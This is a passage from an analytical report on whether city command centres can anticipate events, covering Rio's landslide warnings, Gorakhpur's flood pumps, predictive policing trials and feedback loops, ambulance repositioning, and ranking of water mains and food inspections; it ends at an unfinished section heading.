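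At the medium level, Geo-Rio expects occasional landslides, mostly on slopes that people have cut or built up. At the high level it expects them in many places, including natural slopes, and at the very high level it expects them to be widespread. Each level applies to a whole alert zone and doesn't take into account which hills within it are most likely to fail. There are four zones, the largest of which covers 492 square kilometres.

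### What NASA's model adds

A second tool, LHASA-Rio, narrows down where landslides are likely. The city developed it with the US space agency NASA, whose global version estimates landslide danger every 30 minutes from satellite rainfall data and a map of vulnerable terrain, according to NASA. *Landslide Hazard and Exposure Modeling for Situational Awareness and Response* (Kirschbaum, Mandarino and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Rio version first compares readings from the city's rain gauges with Geo-Rio's thresholds, including one that combines rainfall over the last hour and the last four days. Where the rain is extreme, it checks how prone the ground is to landslides and marks the most dangerous areas on a map. It has run since 2017 and updates every 15 minutes.

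Rio's command centre uses the model as one of its triggers for moving the whole city between operational stages, according to Rio City Hall's *Rio-Nasa Partnership* (2023). Since the summer of 2023, the map has also shown whether an important road runs near a threatened slope, which helps staff decide on closures. City Hall gives no threshold in the model's output for changing stage, so staff seem to make that decision themselves.

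Kirschbaum and colleagues report "excellent performance" in several storms where landslides struck areas that LHASA-Rio had marked. They give no hit rate, and storms that caused landslides can't be used to measure how often the model marks a hill that doesn't slide. The model also depends on Geo-Rio's rain thresholds. If the rain stays below them, it marks no hills, however steep. It therefore helps the city predict where a landslide may happen much more than when. In 2021, adding a rain forecast to give more lead time was still future work.

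### From siren to shelter

Rio installed its sirens after the deadly storms of 2010 and 2011. By March 2019 the system had 165 sirens and 194 shelter points across 103 high-risk communities, and 83 of the sirens had an automatic rain gauge alongside. RioOnWatch describes a two-stage warning. When a gauge reaches its first threshold, civil defence staff text community leaders and trained volunteers, and the sirens stay off. If the danger becomes imminent, the head of civil defence and the command centre's coordinator confer, and the sirens sound if both agree that the storm will cause landslides or flash floods serious enough to justify an evacuation. Residents then turn off the gas and walk to a shelter point.

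This is a form of approval mode, in which a simple rule prompts the decision and two officials make it. The time it takes matters a great deal. Suppose rain falls at 60 mm an hour and passes the 40 mm threshold after 40 minutes. The gauge may need up to 15 minutes to send its next reading, the officials might take 10 minutes to decide, and a family with small children might need 25 to reach the shelter, 50 minutes in all. If the slope fails 30 minutes after the rain passes the threshold, the warning still counts as a hit, but the family has had five minutes' notice. A short-range forecast that the storm will continue lets officials decide before the gauge reaches 40 mm, and is probably the cheapest way to gain time.

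Landslides can also happen when rainfall is below the siren threshold. In April 2019 a landslide killed two people in Babilônia, a favela in the south of the city. The city said the local sirens had not sounded because the rain had not reached the required level, and the mayor promised to revise the thresholds.

### How often the warnings were right

Calvello and Piciullo tested their evaluation method on Rio's records from 2010 to 2012, in two of the four alert zones. They counted hours rather than warnings, and treated landslides that followed one another within 12 hours as a single event. Their hit rate is the share of landslide event hours when the warning level was high or very high. Their false alarm figure is the share of hours at those levels when no landslide event was under way.

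| Alert zone | Area | Hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baía de Guanabara | 390 km² | 83% | 54% |
| Zona Sul | 40 km² | 74% | 91% |

Measured this way, Rio's warnings covered most of the dangerous hours but were also in force for many hours when nothing happened. Calvello and Piciullo suggest that the thresholds are probably too low for the Zona Sul. The zone's size may also matter, because the same rain over a tenth of the area falls on fewer slopes that could fail.

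The false alarm figures make warnings look less accurate than residents would find them. If a warning lasts 18 hours and all the landslides come in the first six, two-thirds of its hours count as false, though residents would call the warning correct. Landslide warnings also tend to outlast the rain, because the 96-hour rainfall total falls slowly.

The hit rates, on the other hand, are flattering, because they ignore landslides that happen alone. The published rates come out only if an hour with a single landslide and no warning counts as a correct all-clear. Adding the lone landslides back, high or very high warnings covered about 66% of landslide hours in Baía de Guanabara instead of 83%. A lone landslide can kill, as Babilônia showed. (Anyone repeating the sum should know that the captions of the two zones' tables appear to be swapped.)

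Small choices by the analyst changed the results even more. When Calvello and Piciullo grouped landslides up to 24 hours apart, the hit rate in Baía de Guanabara fell from 83% to 49% for the same landslides and warnings. The longer grouping added quiet hours between landslides, many of which had no warning. Only seven warnings in Baía de Guanabara and five in the Zona Sul reached the high level or above, and 2011 and 2012 contributed very few landslides, so these rates describe a handful of storms, mostly from 2010. A supplier or city that quotes a single hit rate for landslide warnings should also explain how it grouped the events.

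An earlier evaluation, *The Rio de Janeiro early warning system for rainfall-induced landslides* (Calvello, D'Orsi and colleagues, 2015), measured the same kind of overlap in time for 2010–2013. Neither evaluation tested the sirens, which have separate thresholds and require a human decision before they sound.

### The case for lower thresholds

Silva and colleagues started with landslides in a single community, Rocinha, and checked whether the official thresholds would have flagged each one. Two of them work for Geo-Rio, one as coordinator of Alerta-Rio, so the criticism of the thresholds comes partly from insiders.

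Geo-Rio's reports listed 33 landslides in Rocinha from 2009 to 2017, but only nine had a time reliable enough to compare with the rain gauge. The one-hour threshold flagged one of the nine, the 24-hour threshold two and the 96-hour threshold three. One landslide exceeded two thresholds, so the official rules flagged five of the nine, two of them only at the medium level. The siren thresholds would have flagged between three and five.

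The four misses followed fairly ordinary rain, with less than 25 mm in the previous hour, 85 mm in the previous day and 100 mm in the previous four days. Leaking pipes or badly cut slopes may have contributed, and a rain gauge can't detect either. RioOnWatch lists poor water and sewer infrastructure among the conditions that make favela hillsides more dangerous.

Silva and colleagues propose the lower thresholds in the table for Rocinha alone. Of these, the 96-hour threshold would have flagged all nine landslides, the 24-hour threshold seven, and the one-hour threshold still only one. They conclude that rain over days is a better guide to danger in Rocinha than one hour of intense rain.

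The proposal isn't ready to adopt. The researchers chose the new thresholds by looking at the same nine landslides they then used to test them, so a perfect score was nearly guaranteed. They also left out heavy rain that caused no landslides, as they acknowledge, so they have no false alarm figure. Rain adding up to 50 mm over four days isn't rare in a tropical summer, so the medium level could be in force for much of the season and give people no useful warning. Geo-Rio could easily test this by counting how often the Rocinha gauge passed 50 mm in four days, and on how many of those occasions a slope failed.

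Calvello and Piciullo thought the thresholds too low for the Zona Sul, while Silva and colleagues thought them too high for Rocinha, which is in that zone. Both can be right, because Calvello and Piciullo counted as misses only events with at least two landslides somewhere in the zone, while Silva and colleagues counted every landslide in one steep and crowded community. A threshold can be low enough to cause too many alarms across a whole zone and still be too high for its least stable hillside. This is a reason to set local thresholds, especially as 83 sirens already have their own gauge, but choosing the numbers needs data on far more than nine landslides.

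### Gorakhpur's two hours

A control room can do more about a flood than a landslide, because pumps can remove water but no comparable equipment can hold up a hill. One of the strongest claims for a proactive system comes from Gorakhpur, a low-lying, saucer-shaped city in the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Pumps and crews there used to take 10 to 12 hours to respond to flooding and now take 1.5 to 2 hours, according to NITI Aayog's *With Data Analytics, IoT, & AI, Gorakhpur Builds Predictive, Real-Time Monsoon Resilience* (2025).

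NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published the account "as is", with a disclaimer that it does not validate such submissions. The figure therefore comes from the city or its contractor, Canarys Automations, whose staff work inside the control room. Rahul M (2026), in *UP CM Yogi Adityanath’s Vision*, reports a similar figure of less than one to two hours from the municipal commissioner. The Tribune's *India's urban AI journey can be a role model for Global South*, an opinion piece by an IT ministry official and the head of a consultancy, repeats the claim without a source. Probably none of the three publications checked it.

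The system's design is sensible. According to Rahul M, two automatic rain gauges send readings every 15 minutes, and 110 sensors in the drains send the water level every 2 to 15 minutes. A flood model predicts which areas will flood the next day, and officials use its forecast to position mobile pumps and suction machines. Once the rain starts, the system alerts the responsible officials when a drain is more than 80% full. When a pumping station's collecting tank is more than 60% full, its pumps start automatically.

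The automatic pumps alone could explain most of the faster response. If operators no longer have to travel through flooded streets to switch on a pump, the response is hours faster whether or not anybody forecast the rain. The published figures don't separate this effect from that of the day-ahead forecast, which is the proactive part.

None of these accounts adjusts for rainfall. Crews respond faster in a mild monsoon because fewer places flood at once, so a dry year could produce much of the improvement without any new system. The years being compared are also unclear. NITI Aayog dates the system to 2023–24 and the Tribune piece to 2022, while a company release in Lokmat Times refers to successful deployment since the monsoon of May 2025. The accounts also don't define when the response ends, which could be when the crew arrives or when the road is dry.

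Other figures are just as hard to interpret. The city resolved 70% of about 250 complaints within hours, but around 75 took longer. Its forecasts of rain and waterlogging are more than 80% accurate a day ahead, but if a street floods on 20 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "no flood" every day would be 80% accurate. A hit rate and a false alarm ratio would be much more useful.

The city probably has the data for a fairer comparison. It could compare how long water stood at its 28 known trouble spots before and after the change, in storms of similar intensity, say 50 mm in three hours. It could also compare pumping stations during the same storms. According to NITI Aayog, remote control covered 21 of the 25, and if the other four stayed manual through a monsoon, the difference between the two groups would show what automation contributed.

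### Warnings that came in time

São Sebastião, a town on the coast of São Paulo state, is a clear case of a failed response to a good warning. On 18–19 February 2023, 683 mm of rain fell there in less than 15 hours, compared with a monthly average of 300 mm, and at least 65 people died. *Early warning systems and plans to avert disasters due to extreme rainfall* (Constantino, 2024) reports that Brazil's national disaster warning centre, CEMADEN, had issued alerts days before, and that officials had discussed scenarios with the town's civil defence.

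The rain averaged more than 45 mm an hour. If it fell evenly, it would have passed Rio's one-hour siren threshold within the first hour and its 24-hour threshold within three hours. Even a town that had ignored the forecast could have acted on its rain gauge readings if it had a siren and a place to send people.

CEMADEN's researchers concluded that the town had no effective contingency plan and that the community hardly responded. José Marengo, the agency's head of research, told Constantino that the chain had broken at its weakest link, "vulnerable people". That is an odd place to put the blame, because people on a steep hillside can't follow a plan that doesn't exist, and landslides had swept away or blocked roads in the area. CEMADEN also has an interest in showing that its warning was good, and the town's civil defence did not reply to Constantino's questions. The warning was of very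 heavy rain, not specifically 683 mm, and officials who had seen ordinary heavy rain before may have pictured something much milder.

Marengo and other researchers found problems similar to those in São Sebastião after more than 230 people died in Petrópolis in February 2022 and more than 130 in Recife that May. In both cities they blamed flaws in the warning system and the failure to evacuate people from dangerous areas, as well as the extreme rain and years of building on unstable slopes.

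*Almost like cloudburst* (webindia123, 2026) reports that heavy rain flooded much of Gorakhpur on Saturday 26 September 2026, although authorities had warned of torrential rain across the state. The city's flood centre had been open for more than a year. Four people died in the district, all under falling trees. A local member of parliament said the city hadn't seen such rain for 15 to 19 years and that the administration had made all the necessary preparations. One resident said water that used to drain within an hour or so had stood for four or five hours.

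A reporter's first-hand account in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) describes what that meant on the road. The downpour began after 4 p.m. and eased at about 6 p.m., but at 8 p.m. traffic was still at a standstill in waist-deep water around two of the city's overbridges. A road that normally stays dry was under about a metre of water. The reporter had prepared for rain but had no way of knowing which roads were passable, and drivers were asking one another which way to go.

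This flood doesn't prove that the system failed. The published accounts don't include the flood centre's own forecast for that day, and the water might have stayed longer without its pumps. If drains that can carry 30 mm of rain an hour receive 60 mm an hour for two hours, half the water is left when the rain stops, and clearing it takes another two hours even with an accurate forecast and every pump working perfectly.

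But a city can use a forecast to keep drivers off the roads, and that part of the response seems to have been weak. The city had sensors that could report rising water within minutes, yet a driver caught in the water was relying on strangers for directions. The city could have closed the worst roads at half past four, or sent a map of passable routes to phones, without any extra pumps. The warnings did prompt some action in the region, where schools in several districts closed that Saturday.

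When the flood centre opened, its head said that children could now reach school safely even after hours of rain, Lokmat Times reported. But in August 2026, a month before the big flood, students in Gorakhpur were struggling to get to school along flooded routes, according to Free Press Journal's *UP Monsoon Impact* (2026).

### What a control room can't do for residents

A command centre can start a pump, close a road or sound a siren if it has the equipment and the authority. In Rio, it needs civil defence's agreement to sound the sirens, while in Gorakhpur, software runs the pumps on its own. The centre can measure and correct failures in these actions, but it has much less control over whether a family leaves home.

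Residents first have to hear the warning early enough. Mariluce Mariá Souza, a community leader in Rio's Complexo do Alemão favelas, told RioOnWatch that people often don't hear the sirens until it has been raining for hours. Residents also need training so that they know where to go. In a 2018 exercise in a Rio community of 520 houses, residents evacuated successfully with the help of text messages, sirens, community leaders and 30 health workers. However, exercises don't test whether people can evacuate when mud is flowing down the paths. A municipal hearing a year later revealed that budget cuts had ended many of the training programmes.

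Trust is the hardest part, because even a correct warning looks false to most households. Suppose ten landslides strike a zone with 20,000 threatened homes, and each destroys three. By Calvello and Piciullo's measure the warning was correct, but 19,970 households return to undamaged homes after a night in a shelter. RioOnWatch reports that false alarms have already made residents distrust the system.

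False alarms complicate the case for lower thresholds. The cost-loss rule favours sounding the siren even when the risk is slight, because a night in a shelter is a small loss compared with a death. But the rule leaves out how a false alarm affects the next evacuation. If sirens sound before 60% of deadly landslides and 80% of people leave when warned, 48% of the people in danger get out in time. If lower thresholds raise the share of landslides with a warning to 90%, but repeated false alarms reduce the share of people who leave to 50%, only 45% get out in time.

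Warning smaller areas would ease the conflict, since a siren with its own gauge and threshold could sound without waking people on the next hill. LHASA-Rio's map could help choose which sirens to sound. Rio could also measure the effect on trust directly by counting how many people arrive at its 194 shelter points each time the sirens go off. Calvello and Piciullo deliberately leave evacuation out of their method, and Silva and colleagues compared only rain and landslides, so both studies measure only the first of those two percentages.

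## Can a command centre anticipate crime, emergency calls and equipment failures?

A crime forecast is harder to check than a landslide warning, because the officers who act on it also write many of the records needed to judge its accuracy. Forecasts of ambulance calls and burst water mains are easier to check, because people phone these in regardless of where the city's crews are.

| | What the software forecasts | What the city does | Who records the outcome | How the action affects the record |
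|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Chance of a burglary, say, in one block over the next shift or month | Sends a patrol | Victims and police | Patrols prevent some crimes and discover others |
| Emergency calls | Number of calls from an area in the next hour or so | Moves an idle ambulance closer | Callers, through the dispatch log | Hardly at all |
| Water mains | Chance that a stretch of pipe breaks in the next few years | Repairs or replaces it early | Repair crews | Nobody learns whether a replaced pipe would have broken |
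| Food hygiene | Chance that a kitchen has a serious violation | Inspects it sooner | Inspectors | Records exist only for kitchens they visit |

### Forecasting where crime will happen

Place-based forecasting divides a city into small squares and estimates the chance of a crime in each one. PredPol, once the most widely used commercial program of this kind in the United States, used mathematics from earthquake research. A burglary raises the chance of another one nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of an aftershock, and the effect fades with time.

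Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, write the expected crime rate in a square as λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)), where μ is the square's usual rate, tᵢ is the time of each earlier crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that each one sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a square usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary then doubles the rate to 0.04, and half the increase is gone after about a week. The software ranks all the squares and puts the top 20 on a map for the next shift.

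The formula needs only the type, place and time of past crimes. But it learns from recorded crimes, which include only those that residents reported or officers came across.

### How patrols produce the records that send them back

Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and an officer who patrols either one has a 10% chance of coming across a crime. The police used to patrol the first district more, so the records show 60 crimes there and 40 in the second. If the software divides the next 1,000 patrols in proportion to these records, 600 go to the first district, where officers find 60 crimes, and 400 go to the second, where they find 40. The totals are now 120 and 80. The forecast looks accurate because the proportion hasn't changed, and the crime totals will never show that the two districts have the same crime rate.

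A ranked list makes the feedback loop worse. If the department sends every patrol to the district with the most records, the 1,000 patrols add 100 crime records to the first district and none to the second. The first district now has 80% of the records, and the second can't catch up even if it has twice as much crime.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that when patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crimes, a district with a slightly higher crime rate eventually gets every patrol. This can take a very long time. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, and each district starts with 100 records, it would take about 1.4 million patrols for the quieter district's share to fall from 50% to 35%. The shift is much faster when the rates are further apart or the software discards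 old records, as PredPol did. In a simulation with data on drug use in Oakland, California, one area should have received 57% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in no matter where the police patrol. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the 10% district's share of patrols settles at the x that solves x = 0.10(1 + x) / [0.10(1 + x) + 0.11(2 − x)]. That is 46.4%, close to the district's 47.6% share of the crime. With rates of 10% and 20%, the quieter district gets 27% of the patrols but has 33% of the crime.

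The danger depends heavily on the type of crime. It is modest when a city forecasts burglaries from victims' reports but severe when it forecasts drug offences from arrests, because burglary victims often call the police, partly because insurers want a report, while most drug deals enter the records only when an officer finds them. Victims' reports are biased too, since residents who distrust the police call less often.

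Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding records from each district in proportion to how often the police go there. In the 60–40 example, the department would keep 40% of the 60 new records from the first district and 60% of the 40 from the second, or 24 from each. The totals become 84 and 64, and the first district's share falls from 60% to 57%. It keeps falling towards half as the patrols continue. A department could do this without access to the supplier's code. The method worked in simulations of PredPol, but it assumes that officers and residents record crime equally well in both districts, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't.

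### The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials

Mohler and colleagues ran their trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, over a total of 510 patrol days. Each day a crime analyst and the forecasting model separately chose 20 squares of 150 by 150 metres per shift, and a random draw decided which set the officers received. The maps looked the same whichever set they showed, and officers were told to spend their spare time inside the squares.

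The model chose squares better than the analyst did. In one division, on days when patrols weren't using the model's map, 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars happened inside the model's squares, compared with 2.1% inside the analyst's. The squares covered 1.3% of the division, so both did better than chance, but more than 95% of the crimes happened outside the model's squares.

The effect on crime itself is weaker than its reputation suggests. Patrols using the model's map reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, compared with no directed patrol. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, mistakenly describes the 7.4% as a gain over patrols using the analysts' maps. Those patrols had about half the effect, and that smaller effect was not statistically significant.

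Each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes under the model's map (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 fewer under the analysts' (standard error 0.51). The difference is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so chance could easily account for it, and these results don't show that the model beat the analysts.

A second problem is that the random draw decided which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers went when other calls left them time, and they probably had less time on days with many burglaries. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrol even if patrols prevented nothing. Comparing days with the model's map to days with the analyst's map avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the model's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day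 with the model's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The third division's counts leave out some of the analyst's shifts. Any advantage the model had over the analysts was too small for this trial to detect.

The model did save labour, since each analyst spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day choosing squares. Its choices changed less than the word "predictive" suggests. On average, 97% of the squares it chose in one division were the same the next day, and 62% were the same a month later, so its skill probably came mostly from finding places with long-standing problems. Mohler and another author co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

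RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the other well-known trial, held in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Three police districts received maps from a statistical model that estimated the chance of a property crime in each block over the next month. Three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups paid officers overtime to patrol the marked places. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

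With six districts and few crimes in each, the trial could have missed a real effect. It also didn't follow its plan. The monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place, and effort in the forecast districts fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of those districts fell by 35% compared with their controls. The third forecast district put in far fewer hours, sent officers after truancy and drugs, and saw no significant change. The forecast, the extra work, the tactics or luck could explain the 35% fall, and RAND didn't claim to know which.

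Both trials compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, so they did not test whether concentrating patrols in high-crime places works. There is much stronger evidence on that question from other studies.

### What police control rooms do now

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the city's police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found six that met the strongest standard of evidence. Stand-alone forecasting has since become much less common, partly because some governments restricted it, and suppliers now include forecasting in larger packages of police software.

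R Street is more positive about risk terrain modelling, which maps features of a place that tend to attract crime, such as vacant buildings and liquor stores. Police departments in several American cities cut crime by acting on these maps. This approach suits a command centre better than a list of squares because the response doesn't have to be a patrol. If robberies cluster around a dark bus stop, for example, the city can send the lighting department.

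Many American police forces now run a real-time crime centre, a control room that brings together cameras, number-plate readers, gunshot sensors and sometimes drones. These centres mostly help police react quickly. *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (PERF, 2026) describes how the centre in Scottsdale, Arizona, received a broadcast about two stabbings, located the suspect's car with number-plate readers and guided officers to a shopping mall. In July 2026, PERF, an organisation of police executives, gathered about 35 officials from forces with such centres. They had many anecdotes of success but concluded that the effect on crime was difficult to evaluate rigorously.

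The best evidence that a command centre can reduce crime comes from Chicago, which put small ones in its most violent police districts in 2017. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, compared those districts with a weighted mix of other parts of the city. Shootings and violent felonies fell by 32% in the first month and 21% over the first three, and then the gain seemed to fade. Each district got a civilian analyst, more cameras, gunshot sensors, forecasting software and a daily planning meeting, but no extra officers. The start-up costs were under 3% of each district's share of the police budget. The researchers were not independent of the programme, because their own research centre supplied the first analysts.

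The forecasting software, HunchLab, showed officers a partly random selection of high-crime squares, so researchers could measure whether officers followed its suggestions. In some districts officers spent clearly more time in the squares they were shown, and in others they didn't. Kapustin and colleagues checked whether the second group had good reason, such as patrols being less useful there, and found no sign of it. Some commanders hadn't followed the plan, so the same software produced different amounts of patrol in different districts of one city.

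An earlier RAND evaluation estimated that the Chicago centres reduced crime by 3% to 17%, depending on the type, according to Science Codex's *District-level, real-time crime centers can help police cut crime levels*. Kapustin and colleagues warn that RAND's method can be badly biased when districts start using the centres at different times and benefit by different amounts.

There is better evidence that crime centres help solve crimes than that they anticipate them. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (2024) found that Chicago's centres raised the share of cases that police solved by 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime. Larger figures usually come from weaker comparisons. KIRO 7, a local television station, reported that Seattle's police department said officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when its new centre helped them. But analysts probably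 help most often on calls where there is a suspect to look for, and those calls would lead to more arrests anyway. *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)* (Barao and Mastroianni, 2025) found that shootings in Hartford, Connecticut, were over four times more likely to be solved when there was video. A busy, well-lit street is more likely to have both a camera and a witness, so the video can't explain the whole difference.

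In *The relationship between crime information centers and crime*, Lawrence, Peterson and March (2025) studied ten years of data on Baltimore's district centres. The effects were mixed, but recorded crime generally rose after the centres opened, especially crimes against people and crimes committed outdoors. The researchers think the police were probably detecting crimes that used to go unrecorded. If so, recorded crime can rise because a centre is working, and a city that judges its cameras by that measure could switch off the good ones. A forecast based on those records would also send patrols to wherever the cameras are.

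### Nagpur's 14%

According to a claim that has circulated since 2024, crime in Nagpur, India, fell by 14% after the city installed cameras and linked them to its command centre. Nagpur Today (2024) called the city's progress on safety a standout achievement of its Smart City company. Policy Circle's *Smart Cities Mission* states flatly that the surveillance led to the drop.

The figure comes from an Indian Institute of Management Bangalore study, one of 50 assessments of the national Smart Cities Mission. Deccan Herald's *Smart classes help increase students enrolment in schools* says more cautiously that Nagpur "reported" the decline after introducing the surveillance, which suggests that the number came from the city. According to Legality Simplified's *Impact Assessment Studies on Smart Cities Mission*, the study's question was about crime, "especially crime against women", but the well-known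 figure is for crime overall.

Policy Circle does not say which years the 14% fall in Nagpur's crime compares or what happened in similar cities over the same period, so the fall cannot be credited to the cameras. The choice of years matters a great deal in India, where lockdowns kept people off the streets in 2020 and 2021. If crime fell by 10% in comparable cities without new cameras, Nagpur's cameras could account for about four of the 14 percentage points.

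A 14% drop in all recorded crime is also a lot to attribute to street cameras, which can do little about online fraud or violence in the home. If cameras could affect only half of recorded crime, that half would have had to fall by 28%.

A smaller effect is plausible. *Impact of CCTV surveillance on Crime*, an Indian study of property offences in one medium-sized district, found a significant reduction after police installed cameras. Some crime moved elsewhere, and cameras worked much better in some locations than in others. An accurate figure for Nagpur would therefore have to include crime in the neighbourhoods just outside the cameras' view.

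Nagpur's police have since reported that serious crime in one of the city's police zones fell by 832 cases between 2024 and 2025, and *Tech-driven policing helps Zone 4 police to bring down crime by 31%* (The Hitavada, 2026) credits data-driven methods. Robberies halved, from 60 to 30, which is hard to attribute to chance. The fall in murders from 31 to 23 could easily be chance, because numbers that small often change by eight from one year to the next. Comparing the zone with the rest of Nagpur over the same two years would be an easy way to test whether the methods made a difference.

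Police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, made a similar claim after opening a real-time information centre. The county reported 14% fewer homicides in 2024, according to *Md. Police Agency Points to Real-Time Info Center for Drop in Crime* (2025). The comparison matters because murders fell by about 15% across the whole country that year, by the FBI's count. The county also emphasised a 57% fall in carjackings, which is more interesting.

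None of these figures involves a forecast. Even if the whole 14% were real, it would be evidence for cameras. IIM Bangalore itself lists predicting crime to prevent it as a question for innovation.

### Moving ambulances before the phone rings

Ambulance services have the cleanest data of the three. Their dispatch logs record the time and place of every call and when the crew arrived. Where an ambulance waits doesn't affect how many heart attacks happen nearby, so ambulance forecasts, unlike police forecasts, don't distort the data used to make later ones.

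The forecast is usually simple. Software counts past calls by area and hour of the week and adjusts for things like weather or a football match. If an area averages half a call an hour, the chance of at least one call in the next hour is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, though nobody can predict who will collapse.

Deciding where the ambulances should wait is harder. In 1983, the operations researcher Mark Daskin published a rule that accounts for the chance that the nearest ambulance is busy. If an area makes d calls and each ambulance is busy with probability q, the k-th ambulance within reach of the area adds d(1 − q)q^(k−1) to the expected number of calls that get a quick response.

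A town might have two ambulances, each busy 30% of the time and able to quickly reach only the half of town where it is stationed. If 60% of calls come from the north, stationing both ambulances there covers 55% of all calls, because the second mostly duplicates the first. Stationing one in each half covers 70%. Stationing both in the north is better only when more than 77% of calls come from there. A forecast that the north's share will rise from 60% to 70% for the evening therefore doesn't change where the ambulances should be, even if it is accurate.

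Much of the benefit comes from repositioning ambulances after a call. When the northern ambulance leaves for a hospital, the remaining one covers only the south's 40% of calls, but it can cover 60% by driving north. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei simulated such a rule for a real urban region in 2015. It cut the share of late arrivals by about 17% compared with always sending idle ambulances back to a fixed base. If 8% of arrivals were late before, 6.6% would be late under the rule. The simulation couldn't include crews who are tired of driving between posts, or who arrive at the new post just as the old one gets a call.

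Published field results for response times often reflect faster detection or travel rather than prediction. Police in Las Vegas cut their response time to shootings from six minutes to two with sensors that detect gunfire, according to PERF, because they no longer had to wait for someone to call. In Ranchi, in eastern India, delays between junctions on emergency-vehicle routes fell by 15%, according to NITI Aayog's *AI for Urban Vigilance* (2025), which doesn't give the measurement method. If junctions account for three minutes of a nine-minute drive, a 15% cut saves 27 seconds. Parking the ambulance two kilometres closer would save about four minutes at 30 kilometres an hour.

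A city could test its own positioning rule with a version of the Los Angeles design. It would draw at random, week by week, whether ambulances follow the forecast or return to their usual bases, and compare the share of calls reached within the target time. Whole weeks work better than single days because an ambulance's position at midnight affects the next morning. The dispatch log already holds the outcome, so the trial would cost little more than the draw. (Software that listens for signs of cardiac arrest during a call is a separate matter, since it helps only if the call-taker acts on it.)

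### Ranking pipes and kitchens

Water mains break whether or not anyone has forecast it, and a broken main is hard to miss. Syracuse, a city in New York State, used its repair records to rank mains by their risk of breaking in the next three years. Kumar and colleagues, who built the system with the city, describe it in their 2018 paper *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks*. They tested several ways of picking the riskiest 1% of mains, and counted how many of those picked went on to break:

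| How to choose the riskiest 1% | Share that broke within three years |
|---|---|
| At random | 8% |
| Oldest pipes | 10% |
| Pipes with the most past breaks | 48% |
| Machine-learning model | 62% |

Pipe age was almost useless for predicting breaks. Counting past breaks, which any engineer could do in a spreadsheet, gave most of the gain. The model did 14 percentage points better than that count, which meant about seven more broken mains among the 52 at the top of the list.

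The ranking held up on new data. Kumar and colleagues ranked the mains using records up to the end of 2015, and by the end of 2017 there had been 33 breaks on the 52 riskiest. The city saves money only if it does something about those pipes.

Under the cost-loss rule, an action is worthwhile when the risk exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would avoid. If replacing a block of main costs 200,000 and a break costs 20,000, then even at a 62% risk, replacement avoids an average loss of only 12,400 over the three years. It makes sense only if the new pipe will prevent many later breaks or the street is already open for other work. A leak sensor that costs 1,000 and avoids 10,000 of the damage is worth fitting above a 10% risk. Pipes picked for their past breaks exceed that on average, so the model adds value only through the seven extra breaks it catches, which would be worth about 70,000.

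Replacing a pipe erases part of the record, as pumping out an underpass does, but the effect is much smaller because a city can afford to replace only a few mains a year. The other pipes on the list stay in the ground, and engineers can keep checking how often they break.

Inspection records look more like police records, since inspectors find violations only in the kitchens they visit. But where the law requires a visit to every restaurant, a forecast changes only the order of visits, and the city has a result for each restaurant by the end of the cycle. A department that used the ranking to skip low-risk kitchens would lose this safeguard and could end up in the same loop as police patrols.

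Chicago tested a model for ordering food inspections over two months in 2014. Inspectors kept to their normal schedule, and analysts then calculated what would have happened if they had followed the model's order. With the same number of inspections, they would have found critical violations 7.5 days earlier on average, and 69% of them in the first half of the period instead of 55%. The calculation didn't allow for travel between distant restaurants at the top of the list. The model's inputs also included which inspector was due to visit, because some recorded many more violations than others. Part of what it predicted was therefore the inspector's strictness, and sending strict inspectors sooner doesn't in itself make food safer.

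## Do command centres as a whole improve city services?

Neither ranking water mains nor retiming traffic signals requires a command centre. An engineer can do the first on a laptop, and Boston's traffic department did the second without help from any other service. The case for building a centre is that such tools become more useful when several departments see the same information and somebody can get them to act together. India opened 100 centres on that assumption. Few studies have tested it, and India's national auditor found centres that lacked the working sensors and willing departments that proactive operation needs.

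### The room and its tools

Suppose a city knew how long it takes to reopen a flooded road under four arrangements:

| | No command centre | Command centre |
|---|---|---|
| No water sensors | 120 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Water sensors | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |

In this invented city, sensors alone save 30 minutes, the centre alone saves 15, and the two together save 60. The centre therefore saves 30 minutes if the city already has sensors. If the city opened the centre and installed the sensors in the same year, officials would see only the fall from 120 minutes to 60, and might credit the centre with all of it.

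Most cities install a control room and other new technology together, so their before-and-after figures can't separate the effects. Gorakhpur's faster flood response, for example, may be due to the control room, the pumps that start automatically, or both. The evaluation of Chicago's small police centres had a good comparison group, but it too measured only the combined effect.

### Where Rio's 30% comes from

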